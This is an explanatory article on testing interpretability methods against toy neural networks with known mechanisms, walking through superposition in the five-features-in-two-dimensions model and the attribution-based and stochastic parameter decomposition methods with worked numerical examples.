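# Testing sparse-mechanism recovery on toy neural networks with known mechanisms

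## Why test interpretability methods on networks whose mechanisms are known?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which algorithm a trained neural network runs. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network's outputs are good enough, but it doesn't show what algorithm those numbers implement. Several methods are designed to break a network into mechanisms, which are parts of the computation that each do one simple job and are needed only on some inputs. Checking the results on a language model is hard because nobody has a list of the model's true mechanisms. Researchers therefore also test the methods on tiny "toy" networks for which they have such a list, or believe they do, and use the list as the ground truth.

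### Neurons, layers and features

A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they stay fixed once training ends. Its activations are the numbers it computes as it processes a particular input, so they differ from input to input. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, sums the products, adds a constant called the bias, and applies the function ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero. A layer is a set of neurons that receive the same inputs. If the matrix W holds their weights and b their biases, the layer computes ReLU(Wx + b) for an input x.

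Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, alternate between attention layers and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers. Attention layers move information between positions in a text, and MLP layers apply neurons like those above at each position. Both read from a shared vector, the residual stream, and add their results back into it. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) compares the residual stream to a memory that earlier layers use to pass information to later ones.

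A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a text being in French or mentioning a dog. Networks usually seem to represent a feature as a direction in their activations, which is a fixed pattern across many numbers that grows stronger as the property does. In the simplest case, each direction coincides with one neuron, and a researcher can identify the features by examining neurons one at a time. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reported that this seemed rare in large language models, where many neurons respond to several unrelated properties.

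A neuron may respond to several features because the feature directions are rotated relative to the neurons, which is harmless because no information is lost. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two features at right angles, one per neuron. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, and rotating them back restores the original. The other explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions. Only two directions in a plane can be perpendicular to each other, so a third must overlap with at least one of them. Reading off one feature then also picks up some signal from others, which is called interference. If features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, they seldom interfere, and representing more of them can be worth the interference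 that remains.

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are both tools for dealing with superposition. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild the activations at one place in a network as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each direction is a feature. A transcoder is also wide and sparsely active, but it learns to predict a layer's output from its input, so it stands in for the layer's computation. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, argues that researchers underrated the change from sparse autoencoders to transcoders. A sparse autoencoder with understandable directions validly describes what the activations contain, but a transcoder can predict the right output using a different computation from the layer's.

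Both tools make the set of active features sparse. Other methods look for sparsity in the connections. *CircuitKIT* (2026) describes a transformer as a graph whose nodes are attention heads, MLP layers and neurons, with an edge wherever one node's output is another's input. A circuit is the small part of that graph that causes a given behaviour. Parameter decomposition looks for sparsity in the weights that an input needs. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The weights that hold this fact may be scattered over many neurons and several layers. Changing those weights should change the output on inputs that require the fact, while setting their contribution to zero should have no effect on any other input's output.

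A network can have one of these kinds of sparsity without another. For example, an input may activate only a few features, each of which depends on hundreds of connections. A single stored fact may also be spread across many neurons and still form one vector of weights.

### Five features in two dimensions

The standard test bed is the toy model of superposition that Elhage and colleagues built. The network receives a list of feature values x, squeezes it into a smaller space, and tries to give the list back:

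output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The matrix W compresses the features into a smaller space, and its transpose Wᵀ reconstructs them. Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature in the smaller space. In the training data, each feature is zero most of the time and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) still uses this model and classifies its solutions by how many features the network keeps. The directions can be perpendicular as long as the network keeps no more features than the space has dimensions. Beyond that they must overlap, and the network either drops some features or represents them all.

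Elhage and colleagues found that how the network represents five features in two dimensions depends on how sparse the features are. When the features are often active, it represents the two most important ones on perpendicular axes and drops the rest. When they are active rarely enough, it represents all five, and the columns of W point to the corners of a pentagon.

Neighbouring corners of a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, and the remaining pairs are 144 degrees apart. Suppose every column has length 1, the bias is zero, and one feature is active with value 1. The output for that feature is exactly 1. For the two features on the far side, the input to the ReLU is cos 144° = −0.809, which the ReLU turns into zero, so negative interference causes no error here. For the two neighbours, the input is cos 72° = 0.309, which the ReLU leaves unchanged because it is positive. The output is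 therefore wrong for both neighbours, showing them as present at about a third of full strength.

A negative bias b can remove that error if longer columns make up for the amount it subtracts from the active feature's output. Let s be the squared length of each column. The active feature's output should be 1, so s + b = 1, and its neighbours' outputs should be 0, so 0.309s + b = 0. Solving these equations gives s = 1.447 and b = −0.447. An input of 1 then gives exactly 1 for its own feature and 0 for the other four.

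The repair recovers an active feature exactly only when its value is 1. For a feature of value x the output is 1.447x − 0.447, so an input of 0.5 comes back as 0.276, and anything below 0.309 comes back as 0. Shi and colleagues make the general point that the bias that filters out small interference also shrinks the real signal. Training therefore settles on a compromise. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, derived the best pentagon for data in which exactly one feature is active at a time, with a value distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. Its columns have length 1.170 (squared length 1.370), and its bias is −0.282. The table compares the three settings, and its last column gives the squared error summed over all five outputs and averaged over such data.

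| Squared length | Bias | Input 1: own output | Input 1: each neighbour | Input 0.5: own output | Input 0.5: each neighbour | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.309 | 0.5 | 0.155 | 0.064 |
| 1.447 | −0.447 | 1 | 0 | 0.276 | 0 | 0.032 |
| 1.370 | −0.282 | 1.088 | 0.141 | 0.403 | 0 | 0.016 |

The best pentagon overshoots slightly and has some interference at full strength, but in return it loses less of the weaker inputs. All three settings have a lower average error than the 0.2 that would result from giving two features their own axes and returning zero for the other three.

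That advantage depends on sparsity. In the middle setting, if two features that are not neighbours are both 1, each lowers the other's output by 1.447 × 0.809, and after the bias both outputs are zero. The feature between them on the pentagon receives interference from both and has an output of 0.447, even though its input is zero.

Braun and colleagues propose that this network has one mechanism per feature, consisting of that feature's column of W with zeros everywhere else. When only one feature is active, the other columns should be idle. In the middle setting of the table they are, and deleting them leaves the output unchanged. In the best pentagon, deleting them removes the neighbours' false outputs of 0.141, so the match is close but not exact. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), which describes a later method, adopts the same ground truth. Braun and colleagues, whose own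 method recovered the columns closely, call them "reasonable candidates". That wording is about right, because anyone can inspect the weights of so small a network and check the sums, but treating a column as the unit for counting mechanisms is still a judgement.

### How researchers come to know a mechanism

The surest way to know how a network works is to write its weights by hand. Olah uses a network that computes absolute values with pairs of neurons, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so its mechanism is fully known. Lindner and colleagues automated this approach for transformers with Tracr, a compiler that turns a short human-readable program into weights. One compiled transformer computes, at each position in a text, the fraction of tokens so far that were the letter x. An MLP layer marks every x with a 1, and an attention layer then averages the marks.

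Hand-written networks provide this certainty but are less realistic. Tracr gives every variable its own orthogonal subspace of the residual stream and reserves it through all the layers, even where nothing uses it. *InterpBench* (2024) treats such artificial weights as a threat to the validity of any test based on them. It instead offers transformers trained to follow a known circuit while keeping their weights similar to those of ordinary networks. For some phenomena, hand-written examples were long the only ones available. *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) reports that this was true until very recently for computation in superposition, in which a layer computes more nonlinear functions of sparse inputs than it has neurons.

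Lindner and colleagues tried to make their networks more realistic by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions. They froze every other weight and trained only the compression matrix, partly to match the original network's output at each layer. On a sorting program, the compressed network was almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's, where 1 means the same direction. The original stored each token's target position as a category, with one dimension per position, while the compressed version appeared to store it as a single number. Even this restricted training had moved the network away from the mechanism it was built to have.

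When nobody designed a network's mechanism, researchers have to reverse-engineer it from the weights and activations. The best-known example is modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where 9 + 5 makes 2. Some small transformers trained on this task place the numbers around a circle and multiply the coordinates of two points, which adds their angles. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) named this the Clock algorithm and described other networks that average the two points and work out the answer from where the average falls inside the circle. This Pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which ReLU neurons can easily compute. Researchers can detect it because the network's confidence depends on how far apart the two numbers are on the circle. If they are opposite each other, their average is the centre, which gives no information about the answer.

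Even careful accounts of this kind can be incomplete. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that the Pizza account established what the MLP layer does by listing its outputs for every possible input, but did not explain how the neurons do it. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) then argued that Clock and Pizza networks share a more abstract procedure, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The earlier descriptions still have value, but the correct answer used to score a method would differ between the 2023 and 2025 accounts.

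Researchers sometimes infer a network's mechanisms from its task without inspecting the network. For example, they might train a network to compute a hundred functions and assume it has a hundred mechanisms, one for each. This is the weakest sense in which a mechanism can be "known". A task specifies which outputs should follow from which inputs, and more than one computation can meet that specification, as the Clock and Pizza networks do. A trained network also meets it only approximately, so it may score well without computing the intended functions at all. Inference from the task, unlike reverse-engineering, gathers no evidence from inside the network, where such a mistake might show. The compressed computation model of Braun and colleagues, for instance, seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons, until Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably)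 not Computation in Superposition*, traced its advantage to an unintended mixing of the inputs.

### What a test can settle

Without a ground truth, researchers must rely on indirect scores, such as how well a method reproduces a network's activations or outputs. Shi and colleagues place these scores on a scale of six claims about a feature. The fourth claim is that a replacement preserves the network's behaviour. Evidence for it does not establish the sixth, mechanistic faithfulness, which requires the account also to predict how changes it was not fitted to affect the network's internals and behaviour.

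*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows that a sparse autoencoder can reproduce activations fairly well without finding the features in them. It tested several designs on artificial activations, each the sum of about 20 directions from a known set of 3,200 in a 100-dimensional space. Three designs accounted for 67 to 73% of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the true directions. Another design recovered nearly all of them on one of the two versions of the data. On a language model, only the variance figure would have been available, and the three designs would have seemed to work reasonably well. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) notes more generally that the true quality of a sparse autoencoder can be computed only on synthetic models.

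Failing such a test is more informative than passing it. If a method misses the mechanisms of a five-feature network that anyone can check by hand, there is little reason to trust its results on a language model. If it finds them, it has passed what Lindner and colleagues call "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". A method may succeed by exploiting the simplicity of toy networks, for example where every variable lines up with its own dimension. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) similarly argue in *SynthSAEBench* that the synthetic data researchers commonly use to test sparse autoencoders is too small-scale and unrealistic to be meaningful. Their replacement has 16,384 known features, some correlated and some arranged in hierarchies, as features in language models appear to be.

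A method that fails on a compiled network may still work on a real one because, as Lindner and colleagues acknowledge, it might rely on something that only real networks have. Scores can also mislead if researchers have the wrong mechanisms on their list. A method could then score well by reproducing their error, or score badly despite describing the network correctly.

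## How does parameter decomposition search for a network's mechanisms?

Parameter decomposition lists all of a network's weights in a single vector, θ. The five-feature network has a 2 × 5 matrix W, so its θ has ten entries, not counting the biases. Training adjusts this vector, so Braun and colleagues think it natural to look for mechanisms in parameter space too.

Vectors of this kind have several properties that a mechanism should have. The full vector does everything the network does and the zero vector does nothing, so vectors in between could each do part of that. A vector can span several neurons, attention heads or layers, as the stored fact about the sky might. It can also act on several dimensions together. For instance, some networks place the days of the week around a circle, and a mechanism that works on this circle needs two dimensions.

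The proposal is that θ is a sum of parameter components, each of which is one mechanism:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

Here C is the number of components. For the five-feature network, the components should be the five columns of W. Standard ways of splitting a matrix cannot recover these columns. Singular value decomposition, the best known, produces at most as many pieces as the matrix's rank, which is the number of independent directions in its output. W has rank 2, so this method cannot find five mechanisms.

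Parameter decomposition assumes that mechanisms add up in this way. Braun and colleagues say only experiments can show whether this assumption holds beyond toy networks, although current theories of computation in superposition approximately satisfy it.

### Three demands and a loophole

There are infinitely many ways to split a vector into a sum, so Braun and colleagues set three requirements. The components must add up to the original weights (faithfulness). The network must need as few of them as possible on any one input (minimality). Each component must involve as little computation as possible (simplicity).

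All three are necessary. Without simplicity, the whole network could count as one component, as Lee Sharkey, one of the method's developers, pointed out in *41*, an episode of the podcast AXRP. Without minimality, each weight could be its own component, and explaining one output might take thousands of them. Without faithfulness, the components could produce the right outputs through a computation the network does not perform.

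A decomposition can meet all three demands and still be wrong. For example, a layer whose matrix is the two-dimensional identity returns its input unchanged. Its inputs might point in only three directions, 120 degrees apart. The true description has one component, the identity matrix, which has rank 2. A spurious description has a rank-one component for each direction, which outputs the part of the input along that direction, and a filler component equal to minus half the identity, so that the components sum to the layer's matrix. For an input in any of the three directions, the component for that direction gives the correct output by itself. The spurious description is therefore as faithful and as minimal as the true one, and it is simpler, even though the layer has no separate mechanism for each direction.

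Braun and colleagues rule out such cases with a stricter condition. Ablating (removing or shrinking) any combination of the components that an input does not use should leave the output unchanged. The spurious description fails this test. Removing the components for the other two directions while keeping the filler makes the output half as long as it should be, and removing the filler while keeping those two components makes it one and a half times as long.

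The inputs also affect which components count as separate. Filan asked whether a car's speedometer and steering wheel would merge into one component, since both are in use whenever the car is moving. Sharkey agreed that finding all of a network's mechanisms requires looking at every case in which they can be told apart.

Minimality and simplicity both follow from the minimum description length principle, which holds that the shortest description of some data is the best one. A description of what a network does on an input lists the active components. Identifying one of C components takes log₂C bits, and stating how strongly it acts takes α bits for each unit of its rank. The total to minimise is therefore the sum of log₂C + α × rank over the active components. With 100 components, two rank-one components take 13.3 + 2α bits if listed separately and 6.6 + 2α if merged into one of rank two.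 Merging saves bits if the two are always active together, but can use more if one is often active alone. The value of α therefore controls how finely the network is divided. At zero, everything merges into one component, and as α grows without limit, every component ends up with rank one.

### Attribution-based parameter decomposition

Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), developed by Braun and colleagues, starts with random components and improves them by gradient descent, the procedure also used to train neural networks. Each step changes the components slightly to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far they are from meeting the method's requirements. The network under study does not change.

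The faithfulness loss compares the sum of the components with the original weights. With j running over all the weights, it is

L_faithfulness = Σⱼ (θⱼ − Σᵢ Pᵢⱼ)²

Next, APD estimates how much each component matters for the output on the current input x. An exact answer would require running the network once for every combination of ablated components, so the method relies on gradients. The gradient ∂fₒ/∂θⱼ is the rate at which output number o changes as weight j changes. Multiplying it by the component's share of that weight, and adding over all the weights, gives an estimate of how much the output would change without the component. The component's attribution combines these estimates over all d outputs:

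Aᵢ(x) = √( (1/d) Σₒ ( Σⱼ ∂fₒ/∂θⱼ · Pᵢⱼ )² )

Calculating this takes one backward pass through the network for each output, so a network with 100 outputs needs 100 of them.

Gradients describe the effects of very small changes, but removing a component is a large change. Sharkey gave the example of an attention layer that already attends almost entirely to one position in a text. Suppose there are two positions with scores of 10 and 0, so the first gets 99.995% of the attention. The gradient predicts that changing the score of 10 to 0 would lower this share by about 0.05 percentage points, but the share would actually fall to 50%.

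Once it has the attributions, APD keeps the k components with the highest ones, adds them up to make a new weight vector κ(x), and runs the network again with only those weights. The minimality loss is the difference D between the two outputs, for example the mean squared error:

L_minimality = D( f(x, θ), f(x, κ(x)) )

Reducing this loss trains the k active components to reproduce the network's output on that input without the other components. In some experiments, Braun and colleagues also compared activations inside the network, because the components might otherwise produce the right output through a different computation. In practice, k is an average over a batch of inputs. With k = 0.211 and a batch of 2,048 inputs, APD keeps the 432 highest attributions in the batch, so some inputs can have more active components than others.

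For simplicity, the method should minimise each active component's rank. Rank is a whole number that does not change smoothly, so gradient descent cannot reduce it directly. APD instead penalises singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix acts along each of its independent directions. The rank is the number of singular values that are not zero. For each active component, the penalty is

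L_simplicity = Σ |λ|ᵖ

where λ runs over the singular values of all the component's matrices and p is a number such as 0.9. Compare two matrices of the same overall size, one with singular values 1 and 0 and the other with 0.707 and 0.707. Their penalties are 1 and 1.46, so the loss favours the matrix that acts along a single direction.

Shrinking a component also lowers the penalty, but the components must still add up to the network's original weights. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* says this tension between the two losses makes the correct solution harder to reach.

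The full loss is L_faithfulness + β L_minimality + α L_simplicity, where β and α weight the last two terms. No term enforces the stricter ablation condition, because the second run tests only the case where every inactive component is completely removed. In the three-direction example with k = 1, APD's loss would be lower for the spurious description than for the true one.

### What APD costs and why k is a guess

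Every APD component is as large as the network. In the compressed computation model, Braun and colleagues decomposed two matrices with 100,000 weights in total and used 130 components, which together hold 13 million numbers. If the number of components grew in proportion to the number of weights N, memory use would grow as N². Braun and colleagues call this the very worst case, and suggest that later versions could save memory by limiting components to a low rank or to a few layers.

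Choosing k is a more basic problem, because it requires knowing in advance how many mechanisms a typical input uses. The table gives the main settings for four toy networks. Its last two rows cover the compressed computation model and a version of it with the same 50 neurons split between two layers.

| Network | Average active features per input | k | β | α | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.25 | 0.211 | 1 | 0.7 | 1 |
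| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 2 | 1 | 10 | 20 | 0.9 |
| 100 functions, 50 neurons, one layer | 1 | 1.28 | 1 | 10 | 0.9 |
| 100 functions, 50 neurons, two layers | 1 | 1.28 | 2 | 7 | 0.9 |

If each feature has its own mechanism, the natural choice for k is the average number of active features. Some of the chosen values are above that number and others are below it. For the 40-feature network, k is only half of it. When k is too large, APD must activate more components than an input has active features, so it spreads the computation for one feature over several components. When k is too small, one component has to handle two features. On the one-layer network with 100 functions, Braun and colleagues saw some spreading at k = 1.28, while at k = 1 more components handled two features.

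Sharkey told Filan that the team basically searched for values of k that yielded the known mechanisms. This weakens the tests as evidence for the method, since the team chose the settings partly by using the known mechanisms, which nobody could do for a language model whose mechanisms aren't known in advance.

### Stochastic parameter decomposition

Three of the same researchers replaced most of this machinery in stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), published in June 2025. SPD has no k, no gradient attributions and no full-sized components. It splits each weight matrix separately into rank-one pieces, or subcomponents:

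W ≈ Σᵢ Uᵢ Vᵢᵀ

Each subcomponent has an input direction, Vᵢ, and an output direction, Uᵢ. If a is the vector of activations entering the matrix, the subcomponent computes the number hᵢ = Vᵢ · a and adds hᵢUᵢ to the matrix's output. In the five-feature network, Vᵢ should pick out one input and Uᵢ should be the corresponding column of W.

A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, which allows for mechanisms in superposition. Rank-one subcomponents also take little memory to store. For the compressed computation model, 100 subcomponents in each of the two matrices take up 210,000 numbers, compared with APD's 13 million. The faithfulness loss is the same as before, except that it is averaged over the weights.

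On each input x, every subcomponent has a causal importance gᵢ(x), a score from 0 to 1 for how much the network needs it. If the score is 0, removing all or part of the subcomponent should not change the output. If it is 0.2, shrinking the subcomponent to a fifth of its strength should not change the output, but shrinking it further should. If it is 1, any reduction should change the output.

Measuring importance directly would take too many runs, so SPD trains a tiny network γᵢ for each subcomponent to predict it:

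gᵢ(x) = clip(γᵢ(hᵢ))

The clip function turns anything below 0 into 0 and anything above 1 into 1. In most of the experiments, γᵢ has a single hidden layer of 16 neurons. Its only input is hᵢ, so it has no information about other subcomponents or later layers. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* acknowledges that the γᵢ networks may therefore mark some subcomponents as active when they need not be.

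To test these predictions, SPD shrinks each subcomponent by a random amount within the range that its importance allows. It draws a number rᵢ uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes a mask, the factor that multiplies the subcomponent:

mᵢ = gᵢ + (1 − gᵢ) rᵢ

The mask is always between gᵢ and 1. An essential subcomponent stays at full strength, while an unimportant one can end up anywhere between absent and complete. The masked matrix is W′ = Σᵢ mᵢ Uᵢ Vᵢᵀ, and the network should give almost the same output with it as with the original matrix. The stochastic reconstruction loss is the difference between the outputs, averaged over S draws of the masks:

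L_stochastic = (1/S) Σₛ D( f(x, W′ₛ), f(x, W) )

In practice, one random draw of the masks per training step is enough. Masking every matrix at once makes this loss noisy, so SPD adds a layerwise loss that masks one matrix at a time. This second loss still compares the network's final outputs, and it is averaged over the matrices. It requires an extra run of the network for each matrix, which takes a lot of compute in deep networks.

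SPD uses random masks to check the stricter condition on ablation. In the three-direction example, the spurious description works only if the inactive components are all absent or all complete. At random strengths they no longer cancel, and the output is typically wrong by a quarter of the input's length. SPD's loss therefore penalises the spurious description, which APD's loss would have favoured. The importance networks set only the lower limit of each mask, and the mask's value above that limit is random, so the decomposition cannot rely on these networks to do part of the computation by switching off unwanted subcomponents.

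A subcomponent's causal importance differs from the effect of removing it alone. If two subcomponents cancel each other, removing both leaves the output unchanged but removing either one changes it. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) counts both as important, because some combinations of ablations change the output. If the network has a backup that takes over when an important subcomponent is missing, removing that subcomponent alone can leave the output unchanged, even though the method rightly marks it as important.

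If these were the only losses, setting every importance to 1 would be a perfect solution, since nothing would ever shrink. A penalty on importance prevents this:

L_importance = Σᵢ |gᵢ(x)|ᵖ

The sum covers the subcomponents of all the matrices. Here p can be greater than 1, which would cause trouble in a sparse autoencoder. With p = 2, a sparse autoencoder could lower its penalty by splitting a feature with activation 1 into two with activation 0.5, because 0.25 + 0.25 is less than 1. Splitting a necessary subcomponent leaves two necessary halves, each with an importance near 1, so SPD's penalty doubles. The full loss is

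L = L_faithfulness + β₁ L_stochastic + β₂ L_layerwise + β₃ L_importance

It contains no separate term for simplicity, because every subcomponent already has rank one and belongs to a single matrix.

### One training step in numbers

Suppose a network has a single matrix W and outputs y = Wx, where W multiplies the first coordinate of x by 1.1 and leaves the second unchanged. Suppose also that, at some stage, SPD has three subcomponents, A, B and C, which add up to W exactly. If the next input is (1, 0), the correct output is (1.1, 0).

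| Subcomponent | Reads (V) | Writes (U) | h | Importance g | Random r | Mask m | Adds to output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 1 | (1, 0) |
| B | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | (0, 0) |
| C | (1, 0) | (0.1, 0) | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | (0.06, 0) |

A keeps its full strength whatever r is. B loses 30% of its strength, but this doesn't change the output because the input has no component in the direction that B reads. C's mask is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. The masked output is therefore (1.06, 0), and its first entry is too small by 0.04.

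The mean squared error over the two outputs is 0.04² / 2 = 0.0008. The layerwise loss has the same value because there is only one matrix. The faithfulness loss is zero. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* used p = 1 and β₃ = 0.003 for the five-feature network. With these settings, the importance penalty is 0.003 × (1 + 0 + 0.2) = 0.0036. With β₁ = β₂ = 1, the total loss is 0.0052.

Gradient descent then adjusts everything at once. Raising C's importance slightly lowers the two reconstruction losses by 0.004 per unit of importance and raises the penalty by 0.003. The step therefore increases C's importance from 0.2, which was too low for a subcomponent that still contributes to the output.

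The step also increases the strength of A and C to make up for the missing 0.04, and A's increases more because its mask is larger. Their sum now exceeds 1.1, so the faithfulness loss pushes both down by equal amounts. Over many steps, A should grow towards 1.1 while C shrinks towards zero. As C shrinks, removing it does less damage, and the penalty can bring its importance down to zero too, leaving A to compute alone what the two computed together.

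### Choosing SPD's settings

SPD still has five settings of its own: the three coefficients β₁, β₂ and β₃, the exponent p, and the number of mask draws S. In all the published toy experiments, β₁, β₂ and S were 1. For both the 40-feature network and the compressed computation model, p was 2. β₃ was 0.0001 for the 40-feature network and 0.00001 for the compressed computation model.

β₃ is the difficult setting to choose. If it is too small, several subcomponents count as important for the same feature, and if it is too large, even necessary subcomponents have importances well below 1, so random shrinking damages the output. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* nevertheless calls β₃ much more forgiving than k. In an idealised case without noise or interference from inactive mechanisms, any positive value would work, however small. An importance slightly below 1 also does little harm, since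 an importance of 0.95 allows a subcomponent to shrink by at most 5%.

A very large β₃ also made SPD split one of the compressed computation model's matrices into too many subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues later found that most of this splitting disappeared when they kept the masks from going negative. The original implementation had let masks fall slightly below zero so that training wouldn't stall once an importance reached zero, but this made training unstable.

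*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* also suggests ways to choose the settings when nobody knows the mechanisms. The masked network should perform almost as well as the original, and its remaining error should be no larger than interference could explain. On most inputs, at least some importances should reach 1. Researchers could also insert a known mechanism, such as an identity matrix, into the network and check whether the method recovers it as a single component. A decomposition could pass all these checks and still be wrong about the rest of the network.

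### What the methods leave out

Both methods treat the biases as one extra component that is active on every input, rather than decomposing them. In the five-feature network, each mechanism strictly speaking includes one entry of the bias, so even a perfect result omits part of each mechanism. The biases could in principle be added to each weight matrix as an extra column and decomposed with it, but the published experiments did not do this.

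SPD also doesn't solve how to group subcomponents into mechanisms. It splits a mechanism into pieces if the mechanism has a rank above one or spans several matrices. In the toy experiments, the researchers knew which pieces belonged together and grouped them by hand. APD tries to learn whole components directly, but whether it groups them correctly depends on k and the other settings, which the researchers tuned to the known answer.

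Bushnaq and colleagues later introduced an explicit procedure for grouping subcomponents based on description length. It starts with every subcomponent in its own group and repeatedly merges pairs of groups, mostly choosing the merge that shortens the description most or lengthens it least. The final grouping is taken from the point where further merging no longer shortens the description. They seldom used the procedure in their own analyses because they could usually interpret the subcomponents without it.

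Both methods also favour mechanisms that fit within one layer. APD adds up ranks over layers, and SPD penalises each matrix's subcomponents separately. A computation is therefore penalised more when it is spread over two layers than when it fits in one, even if the algorithm is identical.

Random masks can also miss rare combinations of ablations that ruin the output, so a decomposition may do well on average but fail under some permitted set of masks. Bushnaq and colleagues' version for language models therefore also searches for the worst masks it can find.

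## Does parameter decomposition recover features stored in superposition?

Braun and colleagues first tested APD on the toy model of superposition, with the columns of W as the ground truth. Written as a matrix, the proposed mechanism for feature c is

Z_c = w_c e_cᵀ

Here w_c is column c of W, and e_c is a vector with a 1 in position c and zeros elsewhere. Z_c reads feature c from the input and writes it along the direction w_c. It has rank one because it is the product of a column and a row. The network decodes with Wᵀ, so the same weights are also used to read along w_c and write to output c.

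Singular value decomposition finds no more pieces than the rank of W, so it finds at most 2 for 5 features in 2 dimensions, and at most 10 for 40 features in 10 dimensions. It also requires the pieces' directions to be perpendicular. If the five columns form a regular pentagon, the two singular values are equal, so any perpendicular pair of directions works equally well and the choice between them is arbitrary.

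### Scoring direction and size

Braun and colleagues use two scores to compare a decomposition with the true columns of W. For each true column, they compare the same column in every component and choose the column closest in direction. The mean max cosine similarity is the average cosine similarity between the chosen columns and the true ones. The mean L2 ratio is the average ratio of a chosen column's length to the true column's length. A perfect decomposition scores 1 on both.

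Suppose W has columns (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their best matches are (0.9, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The first match points in the same direction as its column but is shorter, so its cosine is 1 and its length ratio is 0.9. The second has a cosine of 0.8 and a length ratio of 1. Averaging over the two columns gives a direction score of 0.9 and a size score of 0.95.

| Network | Method | Direction | Size |
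|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | APD | 0.998 | 0.893 |
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | SPD | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | APD | 0.996 | 0.935 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | SPD | 1.000 | 1.010 |

APD gets the directions nearly right, with cosines that correspond to angles of about 4 degrees in the small network and 5 in the larger one. But its components are too short, by 11% and 6.5% respectively. Since the components still add up to W, the missing part of each column must be in other components.

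Braun and colleagues suspect that this shrinkage comes from a conflict between APD's minimality and simplicity losses. The simplicity loss counts only active components, so moving part of a column into inactive components lowers this loss but worsens the reconstruction. They also suspect that components pick up small amounts of other features' columns to reproduce the interference in the network's output. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* explains the absence of shrinkage in SPD by noting that its importance penalty applies to the predicted importances and does not penalize the size of the weights.

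The direction score is a weak test in two dimensions. SPD had 20 subcomponents available for the five-feature network, and 20 random directions in a plane would score about 0.98 on average. Fifty random directions in ten dimensions would score about 0.66. The scores of 0.996 and 1.000 on the larger network are therefore much better evidence than the similar scores on the small one.

Neither score depends on what else a component contains, so a "decomposition" with W itself as its only component would score 1.000 on both. On the pentagon, however, a perfect direction score requires five different SPD subcomponents, because each subcomponent is a rank-one matrix whose columns all lie along one line, and no two of the pentagon's columns do. The published plots confirm that five of SPD's 20 subcomponents each contain one column, while the other 15 are close to zero.

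### How hard APD was to train

The small network was the harder one for APD. Braun and colleagues call training on it "very brittle", and they got their result only after changing the method to take attributions from the decomposed network instead of the original. This change did not help on other networks. They blame the brittleness on strong interference between five features in a plane, and found that tuning was less of a problem on larger toy networks.

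For the 40-feature network, APD's developers gave it 50 components so that ten could "die", meaning that no input would activate them any more. They tuned APD knowing the correct answer, so its scores show only that some settings recover the columns. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* reports that SPD needed less tuning and found the columns from different random starting points.

### Feature splitting

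The features that a sparse autoencoder or transcoder finds depend on its dictionary size, which is the number of features it can learn. A larger dictionary tends to replace a broad feature with several narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which a transcoder memorises the data by assigning every training input its own feature.

The problem is easiest to see in a layer that returns its input unchanged. If the layer receives the five pentagon directions, a transcoder can assign one feature to each. A larger transcoder can also add features for common combinations of directions. Fewer features are then active on each input, but the layer still performs only one operation.

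Braun and colleagues argued that parameter decomposition avoids this because its components must add up to the original weights, so it cannot add more of them freely. But it can add more if a filler component corrects the sum, as in the earlier example with three input directions. For the pentagon, let u₁ to u₅ be vectors of length 1 pointing to the corners. The five matrices uᵢuᵢᵀ add up to 2.5 times the identity, so the filler is −1.5 times the identity. The split description then needs one rank-one piece when one feature is active, while the unsplit description needs two on almost every input, so SPD's importance penalty alone would favour splitting.

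SPD's random masks remove this advantage here too. If feature 1 is active and only u₁u₁ᵀ counts as important, the output error is typically 56% of the input's length. Counting all the pieces as important would correct the output, but the filler takes two rank-one pieces, so the penalty would be 7 instead of 2. Bushnaq and colleagues explain that without a filler, the masks partly switch on the unneeded pieces, which makes the output too large and turns it in the wrong direction.

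### The hidden-identity test

To test this, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* inserted an identity matrix I between the two steps of the toy model:

output = ReLU(WᵀIWx + b)

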